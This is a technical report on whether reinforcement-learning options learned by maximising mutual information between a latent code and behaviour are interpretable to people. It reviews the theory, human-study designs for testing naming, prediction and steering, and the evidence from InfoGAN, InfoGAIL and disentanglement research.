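# Are options learned by mutual-information skill discovery interpretable to humans?

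## Options, latent codes and mutual information

Mutual-information skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the consequences of its actions. These methods give an agent a set of numbered behaviours that nobody has described in advance. Training makes the behaviours different enough that a classifier can identify the active number from what the agent did. Researchers in this area usually call such a behaviour a "skill", but the more exact term is "option", which was formally defined in 1999.

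### Agents, policies and options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, lay out the standard reinforcement learning framework. At each time step, the agent perceives the state of its environment, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and picks an action, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of picking each action a in each state s. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

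An option, as Sutton and colleagues defined it in 1999, has three components: a policy that the agent follows for a while, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which the agent may start the option. In their open-the-door example, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The termination condition is met when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door. An upper-level policy, called the gating policy, chooses which option to follow next.

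People hope options will be interpretable partly because of this layering. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) contrast the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to make sense of, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person could follow and correct. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. A person who writes an open-the-door option names it and knows what it does before the robot moves, but when an algorithm constructs the options, nobody has named them or knows in advance what they do.

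*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduces DIAYN, a method that conditions a single policy on a latent code z, usually a number from 1 to K. At the start of each episode (one run, from reset to end), the agent draws a code at random and keeps it until the episode is over. The policy receives the code as an extra input beside the state, so π(a|s) becomes π(a|s,z), and fixing z picks out one option. Two of the three components in the 1999 definition, where an option can start and when it stops, are almost trivial here because every option starts and stops with the episode. Before training, code 3 isn't tied to any particular behaviour. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, want a code's meaning to be "arbitrarily assigned" during training, and a second run of the same program could just as well attach code 3's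 behaviour to code 7.

### Entropy and mutual information

The training signal comes from information theory. The entropy of a random variable measures how uncertain it is. For a latent code Z with probabilities p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If K codes are equally likely, the entropy is log K, the largest value it can take. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about the code that remains, on average, after an observer has seen the behaviour X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

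I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Take two options, each drawn half the time, so that H(Z) = log 2 = 0.693 nats. Suppose an observer can recover the code from behaviour with 90% accuracy and that errors are symmetric: whatever the agent does, one code has probability 0.9 given that behaviour and the other has 0.1. Then

H(Z|X) = −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.325 nats,

and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, against a maximum of 0.693. An accuracy of 50% is guessing and gives zero, while 99% gives 0.637. The scale is far from linear in accuracy. An observer who is right nine times out of ten still has nearly half of the original uncertainty.

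Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(X) − H(X|Z), which is high when behaviour varies widely overall but little within any one option. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, start from this form but switch to H(Z) − H(Z|X), because computing H(X) requires the distribution of behaviour averaged over all options, which is hard to obtain. Other methods keep the form with H(X). *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on a line of work that optimises H(X) explicitly to make the agent explore.

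### From an unknown posterior to a reward

Computing H(Z|X) requires the posterior p(z|x), the probability of each code given the behaviour. Bayes' rule supplies it on paper:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / Σ p(x|z′) p(z′).

The probability p(x|z) that option z produces behaviour x is hard to compute. It depends on the policy and on how the environment responds at every step. The agent generally has no formula for those responses, so it can only run the option and observe what happens. Each policy update also changes p(x|z).

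Researchers train a discriminator, q(z|x), to approximate the true posterior p(z|x). It takes in behaviour and outputs a probability for each code. Papers also call it a decoder, a posterior or an inference function. No one has to label its training data, because the agent draws the code itself, so each run yields a behaviour paired with its true code. Supervised learning on these pairs raises log q(z|x).

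Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, supply the justification, which they worked out for communication over noisy channels. Write E for an average over codes and the behaviour they produce, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|x)]

= H(Z) + E[log q(z|x)] + E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|x))]

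≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|x)]

= E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)].

The second line adds and subtracts log q. The third drops the divergence, which can only lower the total. The result is the variational lower bound, which is exact when the discriminator matches the true posterior. In the two-option example, a discriminator that correctly outputs 0.9 and 0.1 recovers the full 0.368 nats. An overconfident one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 but is still right 90% of the time gives a bound of 0.224 nats. The difference of 0.144 nats is the dropped divergence. A low bound can therefore mean either that the options look alike or that the discriminator is poor.

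The quantity inside the last average is one that the agent can compute from its own experience:

r = log q(z|x) − log p(z).

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use r in place of a task's reward. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) work out its range for K equally likely codes in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*. A discriminator that ignores the behaviour and guesses uniformly gives a reward of zero, and a perfect one gives log K. A confident mistake lowers the reward by more than a correct identification can raise it. With two codes and outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, a correct identification gives 0.588 and a mistake gives −1.609. If nine in ten identifications are correct, the average is again 0.368. Strouse and colleagues also interpret the average reward as the logarithm of an effective number of options, which is about 1.4 in this example, although the agent has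 two codes.

Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator. The agent draws a code, acts and collects r. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make the code easier to recover, and supervised learning adjusts the discriminator to recover it better. Strouse and colleagues describe this as a cooperative communication game in which the behaviour is the message. p(z) is usually uniform and fixed, in which case H(Z) is already at its maximum and training can increase the mutual information only by reducing H(Z|X).

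The reward can discourage exploration. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, repeat a calculation by Campos and colleagues that shows why. The agent receives log K in a familiar state that identifies its code, but log(1/K) + log K = 0 in a state new to the discriminator, which can only guess the code there. An agent that has found a few easily recognised states near its starting point therefore has little reason to leave them.

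### What the discriminator sees

So far X has stood for "behaviour", but the main methods differ in what they use for X. Strouse and colleagues write the general objective as the mutual information between the code and some feature of the trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Four features are common.

- **The final state.** In variational intrinsic control (VIC), Gregor and colleagues infer the option from where it ends, given where it began. The route does not count.
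- **Every state.** The DIAYN discriminator looks at one state at a time, and the agent receives a reward at each step.
- **The whole trajectory.** VALOR, the method of Achiam and colleagues, decodes from a sequence of states, so the order of events can tell two options apart.
- **The state-action pair.** Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Advantage-Weighted Information Maximization*, use a situation together with the action taken in it.

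Some variants give a discriminator only part of the agent's observations. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the same lower bound but uses several discriminators, each with its own portion of the robot's observations.

The mutual information between the code and the behaviour can be zero or maximal for the same pair of options, depending on which part of the behaviour is measured. For example, an agent might walk once round a ring of cells, clockwise under code 1 and anticlockwise under code 2, with a state that records only the current cell. The final state carries no information about the code, because both options finish where they started. A single state from the walk carries none either, because both options visit every cell equally often. The whole trajectory identifies the code and so carries 0.693 nats, the maximum for two equally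 likely codes. A single state-action pair carries the same amount, because the action taken in any cell reveals the direction of travel.

Including actions in the discriminator's input can also separate options that look identical from outside. Eysenbach and colleagues leave actions out for this reason. In their example, a robot arm grips a cup. If the cup does not move, an onlooker cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing, but a discriminator with access to the motor commands could.

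### Rewarding behaviour and sorting it

The formula I(X;Z) serves two rather different purposes, and papers on options cite both lines of work side by side.

In VIC, DIAYN and VALOR, the agent receives a code first and then acts according to it. The objective rewards the policy for making options recognisable, so when two options resemble each other, the policy gets more reward by making them more distinct. *UpSkill* (2026) applies this kind of objective to language models.

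The other use is clustering, in which a model p(z|x) learns to assign each existing sample of behaviour to one of K groups. The model's output is itself the posterior, so no approximation is needed, and averaging that output over the samples gives p(z). Raising H(Z) favours groups of equal size, and lowering H(Z|X) favours clear-cut assignments. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) traces the idea to work by Bridle and colleagues in 1992 and warns that, without a further constraint, the objective may divide samples into equal groups regardless of how close together they lie. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023) applies the mutual information between the code and the state-action pair to demonstrations of uneven quality.

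Osa and colleagues' method belongs with the clustering work, although it is a reinforcement learning method and its samples come from the agent's own recent experience. It sorts state-action pairs into groups and trains a separate option policy on each. The agent gets no bonus for being recognisable, and the mutual-information term doesn't make the sampled behaviours more different than they already were. A person may therefore see subtler contrasts between the options than DIAYN's reward would encourage, or divisions that follow the structure of the task more closely, and the formula doesn't determine which.

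This report examines the claim that options are interpretable to people when an agent learns them by maximising the mutual information between a latent code and the agent's behaviour, in particular its state-action pairs. Klissarov and colleagues observe that inferring the code from behaviour enforces only that different codes are separable. Osa and colleagues nonetheless formulate their problem as learning "discrete and interpretable" representations of states and actions.

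## What it means for an option to be interpretable, and how each meaning can be tested

Describing options as interpretable could mean at least four things. Options are distinguishable if a discriminator can recover the latent code from behaviour. Maximising mutual information promotes this property, which does not involve human judgement. An option is nameable if different people independently give it the same description, and predictable if a person who knows it is active can foresee what the agent will do in a new situation. Options are steerable if a person can choose among them to get a result they want.

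Suppose a four-legged robot has learned several options on a square floor. It stands still under options 1 and 2, but bends one knee two degrees further under option 2. A discriminator that receives the joint angles separates the two perfectly, while people watching see a robot standing still both times. Under option 3 the robot walks, and all ten viewers write "walks forward", but every clip they watched began with the robot facing east. The robot has learned to reach the east wall, so if it starts facing west, it turns round before walking. Option 3 is therefore nameable, but the viewers still predict it wrongly. Clips from more starting positions would teach them to predict it, but they still could not get the robot to the west wall unless some other option went there, because steerability depends on the whole set of options.

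The four properties don't build on one another in a fixed order. For example, a player can learn by trial and error which button gets a character over a ledge without having a word for the movement. People may also see that two clips come from different options without being able to describe either, which is a weaker ability than naming them.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. They criticize much of the field for relying on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels.

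Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. For options, an operator might control a warehouse robot using its options for a working day. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with human-produced ones, and the natural counterpart here is a set of options written by an engineer.

Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that anyone can take part. In forward simulation, for example, participants receive an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output. For options, the explanation is the active option's number plus any behavior the participant has already seen from that option.

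Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal quantity as a proxy for interpretability, without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that quantity. Discriminator accuracy, mutual information and plots of how the options divide up the data all belong to this type of evaluation. They are direct evidence that options are distinguishable, but they would be evidence that options are nameable, predictable or steerable only if someone had shown that they track human judgement. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the claim match the type of evaluation, so claims about these three properties need tests with people.

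### Testing names, predictions and control

To test nameability, a researcher shows several people clips of one option and asks each of them to describe it in a sentence. It is hard to judge whether the sentences agree, because a vague one such as "the robot moves" agrees with nearly any other. If the robot walks under every option, raters will also agree perfectly on "walks" for all of them. A second group of people can then test the descriptions by matching new clips to them. Vague descriptions fail this test because they fit every clip.

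Testing predictability requires forward simulation, in which participants predict what an option will do in states they have not seen. They watch the option run from a few starting positions, then see a still image of a new starting position and choose from four possible continuations. Some participants should answer without knowing which option is active. If they do as well as the others, participants can work out the answer from the physics of the scene alone.

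The starting positions should include those in which other options leave the agent, because a test that starts every clip from the same reset position would miss effects that depend on posture. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained humanoid robots to box and found that an option's effect can change with the robot's posture. From ordinary standing positions, their options produce walking, guarding and punching. After a backward lean, the next option can use the stored momentum for a much stronger forward punch. They suggest that an option can stay predictable within each of a few such regimes, but that too many would make the controls hard to understand.

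To test steerability, the researcher sets a goal, lets people choose options, and records how often and how fast they succeed, as Rho and colleagues did with mazes. The researcher should compare these results with those from random choices, which may reach the exit of a small maze anyway, and with those from a different option set after the same practice time, because people can get used to almost any controls.

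### Picking out the one that does not belong

A fourth test comes from research on text. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into K topics, each a probability distribution over words. Like options, topics come out of training numbered but unnamed. Practitioners typically assumed that people could make sense of them, and *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption.

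They fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. In the word intrusion task, a participant saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, had low probability in that topic but high probability in another, so that participants couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Among *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig* and *cow*, most people readily pick *apple*. A random guess is right one time in six. Eight online workers did each batch of ten tasks, and a topic's score was the share of workers who found the intruder. One topic contained *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers missed the intruder because they chose *taxis*, which the model had put in the topic.

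A companion task tested whether the topics matched the documents. Participants read the title and opening sentences of an article and saw four topics, three of which the model had assigned high probability for that article. They had to pick the fourth.

The usual measure of a topic model's quality was held-out likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the words of documents it did not train on. The correlated topic model generally did best by this measure. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its log-likelihood per word was −7.387, against −7.427 for a simpler model, latent Dirichlet allocation. Yet its topics did worst when people evaluated them. Across the models, those with higher likelihood tended to have lower word intrusion scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that more fine-grained topics are less useful to people.

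Like held-out likelihood for topics, discriminator accuracy for options is quick to compute, objective and easy to mistake for a measure of meaning. The 2009 result is about words, so it doesn't establish that accuracy and meaning diverge for options too, but it is a reason to check.

Doshi-Velez and Kim class the intrusion test as a form of forward simulation. It is easy to adapt to options. A viewer watches five clips of one option and one clip of another, in random order, and picks the odd one out. All six clips need the same length, camera and range of starting states so that viewers can't identify the odd clip by its background. A high score means that people can see a difference between the options, which is a stronger property than distinguishability but a weaker one than nameability. For options 1 and 2 of the four-legged robot, viewers would pick the right clip about one time in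 six, the rate expected from guessing.

### User studies of explainable reinforcement learning

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make a trained agent's decisions understandable, and some have tested people's predictions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, of which only 16 included a user study.

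Their own study comes close to what a test of options would need. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. They chose goals that were easy to understand and would produce visibly different behaviour. A hundred people then saw an explanation of one agent's decisions and chose which of the four goals it had, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

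| Explanation shown | Correct | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's coming rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the image regions that influenced it | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Watching the agent act helped participants most, which is encouraging for teaching people options through clips. But they still got nearly half of those questions wrong, even though the researchers had picked the goals to look different, an advantage that options picked by an algorithm don't have.

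People felt they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos (last column), but they did little better than chance with them. Those who were "very confident" in an answer based on a next-action description were right 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot establish whether an explanation works. A researcher who finds the options clear after watching a few clips is also giving a self-report, and has the advantage of knowing how the agent was meant to behave.

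Other recent studies use similar measures on a smaller scale or with a different target. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in a simple strategy game. They got 8 out of 8 right with a diagram of cause and effect, and 4 out of 8 with earlier game states and a score for each feature's influence. If the 16 answers are treated as independent, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give people a simplified copy of the agent's policy, such as a decision tree, and have them work out its action in a given state. This tests whether people can follow a written rule, which someone who knows an option only from watching it doesn't have.

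In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), every participant answered prediction questions with both the new explanations and a baseline, and the researchers varied which came first. This design is worth copying in a comparison of option sets, where order would also matter because people who have watched a robot use one set know more about the robot when they see the next.

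None of these studies concerns options learned by maximising mutual information, but they provide methods for testing interpretability. They also show that people can be poor at predicting agents they believe they understand.

### Vision-language models as raters

Recruiting people is slow, and some researchers now use vision-language models, which take in images or video and produce text. Rho and colleagues recorded one five-second clip of each option and had Gemini 3.6 Flash describe it in a sentence. A second model turned each sentence into a vector e, and the score for a set of options was the average of

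1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

over all pairs of options i and j, so descriptions with different meanings raise it. The prompt let the model answer "no semantic meaning", in which case every pair containing that option counted as zero. With five options there are ten pairs, and one meaningless option wipes out four of them.

This is a sensible guard against rewarding gibberish, but the score measures how much descriptions differ between options. To be nameable, an option must also be described similarly by different raters, which can't be tested with one rater and one clip. A model that made up a new story for each clip would score well. The prompts also affect the descriptions. For a robot arm, the model had to state which region of the table the arm moved over, so it could hardly describe the options in any other terms.

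How well such models substitute for people depends on the task. In *Beyond Screenshots* (2026), nine models described animations in software interfaces, and a language model scored each description from 0 to 5 for similarity to a summary of ten people's descriptions. Average scores ranged from 2.71 to 3.47. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) reports that models matched experts' ratings of narration for blind viewers about as closely as human raters did, but the models' reasons were often generic or misapplied the criteria.

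Models have done less well at judging agents from video. In *BrowserArena* (2025), people and models compared pairs of web-browsing agents on 25 tasks and chose a winner or a tie. GPT-4o agreed with the people 68% of the time when it had both a written log and an animation of the screen, and 79% with the log alone. With only the animation, agreement fell to 48%, while the model's stated confidence rose. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) reports that some video models rate too generously. Newer models may well do better, and a researcher can easily check by comparing a model's ratings with people's on a sample of the same clips.

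### What to compare the options with

People readily find meaning in movement, so a test needs to measure how much they would find even if the options were not interpretable. For a method that sorts existing behaviour into groups, such as Osa and colleagues', the simplest control is to assign the same state-action pairs to K groups at random and train an option on each. For a method like DIAYN, the researcher can shuffle the option labels on the clips. If the learned options are interpretable, raters should do better with them than with these controls.

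A harder comparison uses k-means, a standard algorithm that places K centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one. If people can name k-means groups of the same state-action pairs just as easily, the interpretability comes from the data and the task, not from the mutual-information objective. Options from other methods without a mutual-information objective can also serve as the comparison. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) built options from robot demonstrations using k-means, a learned codebook and labels saying which task each demonstration belonged to. They too describe the results as "semantically meaningful, aligning with human intuition". Because researchers make the same claim for methods with quite different objectives, only a side-by-side test could show whether any of those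 objectives makes options more interpretable.

Training also starts from random numbers, and a different seed can give different options. Rho and colleagues report that their seeds produced different sets, though walking and striking turned up repeatedly. Readers can't tell from a single run whether it was typical, so raters should see options from several. A program should draw the clips at random from all those recorded, including those in which the robot falls over or does nothing, because researchers who pick clips themselves will tend to choose ones that fit the names they already have in mind. The raters shouldn't know which method produced which clip.

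### How many right answers are enough

Say people see clips one at a time and match each to one of four options by its description. There are 60 judgements, 15 for each option. A guesser is right with probability 1/4, so the expected number correct is 60 × 1/4 = 15, with standard deviation

√(60 × 1/4 × 3/4) = √11.25 = 3.35.

If the raters get 27 right, their score is (27 − 15)/3.35 = 3.6 standard deviations above chance. Guessing would produce 27 or more about six times in 10,000. These figures apply only if raters can use a description more than once. If they instead received four clips at a time, one per option, and had to use every description exactly once, the standard deviation over 15 rounds would be 3.87, and 27 would be 3.1 standard deviations above chance.

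So the raters aren't only guessing, but they are wrong more often than right, and a single obvious option could account for the whole effect. Suppose the robot falls over under one option and everyone recognises it, which gives 15 correct answers. If raters guess among the other three descriptions for the remaining 45 clips, they will get about 15 more right, for a total of 30. Towers and colleagues saw something similar with their reward forecasts. Accuracy was 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards, and close to chance for the other three. Papers should therefore report results for each option.

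The calculation also assumes that the 60 judgements are independent, and judgements by the same person usually aren't. For example, one rater might make all 60. If this rater can tell the four kinds of clip apart but has no idea which description goes with which, they might guess a pairing at the start and stick to it. Each description they match correctly then gives 15 correct judgements. Of the 24 possible pairings, 7 match at least two descriptions correctly, so the rater has a 29% chance of scoring 30 or more. The standard deviation of the score is 15, rather than the 3.35 expected from independent guesses, so 27 correct would be unremarkable.

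Even if the rater's skill is real, other people may not share it, since the rater may know the robot well. Sixty people making one judgement each would be much stronger evidence. With fewer people, the analysis should treat each person's total as a single observation. Similarly, if all 60 people judge the same four clips, the results may not generalize to other clips.

### A negative report

*Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (Young and Sutton, 2023) mentions options that nobody could make sense of, which papers seldom do. Before each move, its method runs a search that simulates many possible futures to find good actions. Training produces a set of options such that, in every state, at least one of them chooses the same actions as the search for the next several steps. The method does not maximise mutual information.

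In a simple environment called Compass, the agent has to reach one edge of a grid without knowing in advance which edge carries the reward. The four options it learned corresponded almost perfectly to up, down, left and right. In a harder environment, the agent could move through a maze only by walking to one of four buttons on a separate grid, one for each direction in the maze. Planning with five learned options worked far better there than planning with a single policy, but Young and Sutton say they did not find these options "particularly interpretable".

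They also measured how much the option revealed about the first button the agent reached, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of each option from each state. Across all states, the mutual information between option and button was 0.19 and the button entropy was 1.31, so knowing the option removed about 15% of the uncertainty about the button. Within a single state, the figures were 0.36 and 0.87, a reduction of about 41%. An option's effect therefore depended heavily on where the agent was, and a person who knew only the option's number could not have predicted the button well.

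The researchers reached this verdict by inspecting plots themselves, without outside raters. They did not use mutual-information training, so the verdict isn't evidence against it. But it does show that usefulness and interpretability are different, since options that greatly helped a planning algorithm made little sense to the people who built it. In Compass, the same method produced options that anyone could name, which is a reason to distrust demonstrations in a single simple environment.

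## InfoGAN and InfoGAIL: where the expectation of interpretable codes came from

Osa and colleagues cite three earlier papers as having shown that maximising mutual information can produce an interpretable representation. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to images, *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (Hu, Miyato and colleagues, 2017) to clustering, and *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) to an agent imitating human drivers. In all three, the researchers inspected the results themselves or compared them with categories they already knew, and did not ask other people to name or use the codes.

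### A code that controls an image

InfoGAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks are trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the other network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. GAN papers call this second network the discriminator, but it doesn't guess a latent code. The generator's images come to resemble the training data, but nothing makes any one of the random numbers correspond to a feature that people would recognise.

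Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into noise z and a latent code c, and added a network Q(c|x) that guesses the code from the image x. Training solves

min over G, Q and max over D of V(D,G) − λ(E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)).

V(D,G) is the standard GAN objective, which the generator G minimizes and the discriminator D maximizes. The bracketed term is a variational lower bound on the mutual information between the code c and the generated image, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, nothing in the objective requires the image to depend on c.

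InfoGAN's main test used the handwritten digits in MNIST. The generator received 62 noise variables, a code with ten equally likely values and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. In a run with the ten-way code, the lower bound on mutual information quickly reached about 2.30 nats, the maximum possible (log 10). Changing the ten-way code usually changed the digit. When the researchers matched each of its values to one digit, the code classified MNIST digits with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. One continuous code controlled the digit's slant and the other its width, and both still had these effects at values up to 2, outside the training range.

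The 5% figure is good evidence that anyone who reads digits could name the code's ten values. But the mutual information doesn't explain why the code came to represent digit identity, since ten distinct ranges of slant would also give 2.30 nats if Q could recognise them. In the same paper's experiment on celebrity photographs, a categorical code did divide up a continuous quantity, the direction the head was turned. The ten-way code probably matched the digits partly because the researchers knew there were ten digits and gave it ten values.

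InfoGAN's results on computer-generated faces and chairs, where continuous codes controlled pose, lighting and width, depended more on the researchers' choices. For each factor, they showed whichever of five random runs most resembled earlier results from supervised methods. They also used different training settings for different factors. For chairs, they set the weight on the continuous code to 10 to get rotation and 0.05 to get width. Making these choices required knowing what to look for.

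### Clusters scored against known labels

Hu and colleagues used mutual information to train a deep network to cluster data into K groups. Because that objective alone allows quite arbitrary groups, they penalized the network for changing its prediction when the input changes slightly. This penalty tends to push the boundaries between groups into regions with little data. One version changes the input with random noise, while the adversarial version uses the small change that would alter the prediction most.

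They set K to the true number of classes and matched groups to classes in the way that gave the best score. The table shows the percentage of items assigned to the right class. Weight decay, in the third column, is a general penalty on large network weights.

| Data | k-means | Mutual information, weight decay only | With random noise | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 53.2 | 58.5 | 89.6 | 98.4 |
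| House numbers | 17.9 | 26.8 | 35.9 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 34.4 | 40.3 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| Omniglot characters | 12.0 | 5.8 | 16.4 | 24.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | 15.5 | 25.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

On MNIST, mutual information with weight decay did little better than k-means, and most of the gain came from the smoothness penalty. On Omniglot, which was much harder, accuracy rose from 24% to 70% when the researchers also penalised the network for changing its prediction after an image was rotated, scaled or shifted. That penalty encodes human knowledge about which differences don't matter in handwriting. For the photographs, they replaced raw pixels with features from a network already trained to classify images, because the method would otherwise have grouped them mainly by colour.

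Hu and colleagues mention ease of interpretation as a reason for wanting discrete codes, but they measured agreement with labels. Osa and colleagues, who include Hu's co-author Sugiyama, use a simplified form of Hu and colleagues' smoothness penalty. Osa and colleagues add white noise to states and actions, which is closer to the random-noise version of the penalty than to the adversarial one.

### Driving styles from demonstrations

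Li and colleagues came closest to learning options. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which applies the GAN contest to behaviour. The agent's policy replaces the generator, and an opposing network is trained to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from a human expert's. InfoGAIL gives the policy a latent code, fixed for each run, and adds the lower bound on mutual information to the objective. Ideally, a discriminator would infer the code from the whole trajectory, but this took too much computation for long sequences of images, so it uses one state-action pair at a time.

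In a synthetic test, an agent moved around a plane at constant speed by choosing its direction. The unlabelled demonstrations contained three kinds of roughly circular path, and the code had three values. InfoGAIL learned one kind of path for each value. GAIL also produced circular paths but didn't separate the three kinds.

The driving test used a racing simulator, with camera images as the main input and steering, acceleration and braking as the actions. The researchers chose two manoeuvres with two styles each: taking a turn in the inside or outside lane, and passing another car on the left or right. For each manoeuvre, they had 80 human demonstrations of 100 frames each and let the code take two values. By the end of training, each value produced one of the two styles, with a few exceptions.

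InfoGAIL then ran the discriminator on the human demonstrations to test whether it sorted the state-action pairs by style. It classified almost all of the turning pairs correctly and 81.9% of the passing pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the same passing data, k-means reached 55.4% and a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, reached 90.8%. One likely reason for the errors in passing is that a single frame taken before the driver commits to a side may fit either style.

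The method beat k-means by more than 26 points, which suggests that it contributed something beyond ordinary clustering. But the researchers had selected demonstrations in two styles they could name before training began, and the code had exactly two values. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known division, which is easier than finding a meaningful one when nobody knows whether it exists or how many parts it has.

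### The impossibility theorem

InfoGAN's continuous codes are an attempt at disentanglement. Disentanglement assumes that a few underlying factors, such as the slant and width of a digit, generate the data, and it aims for a representation in which changing one factor changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

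A simple case shows why. Suppose slant z₁ and width z₂ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and they determine z₁ and z₂ exactly. A generator that took u and v as inputs could therefore produce the same distribution of images as one that took slant and width. But changing the slant alone changes both u and v. A method that uses only the images cannot identify which pair is the "true" one, and a representation that matches one pair mixes up the other.

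The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. One can convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate as above and convert back. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new variable depends on every old one. Infinitely many rotations have this effect.

The theorem covers InfoGAN's slant and width codes. It doesn't cover a single discrete code, such as InfoGAIL's or an option label, because such a code has no density and no second factor to mix with. The theorem also doesn't rule out success in practice, since, as Locatello and colleagues point out, real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit.

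To see how often that happens, they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven image datasets, six settings per method and 50 random seeds. They scored each model on how well it separated the known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

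All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, so these experiments provide little direct evidence about InfoGAN. The standard VAE objective even penalises mutual information between data and code. The warning about random seeds still applies to InfoGAN.

Disentanglement can go together with human understanding, but the two are not the same. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, described some methods as "widely believed but never shown" to be more interpretable than others. They gave people controls, mostly sliders, and asked them to turn one image into another. With simple shapes, 15 participants solved 75% of the problems when each control changed one factor, such as size or horizontal position. They solved 51% with a VAE's codes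 and 15% with those of an ordinary autoencoder, which mixed the factors heavily. This task tests how well people can steer a model, and a similar one would suit options.

### When the data do determine the factors

More recently, researchers have studied which assumptions are enough to make a model identifiable, meaning that the data determine its factors, apart from harmless changes such as their order or units. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives identifiability from how the factors act on the data, without assuming the factors are statistically independent.

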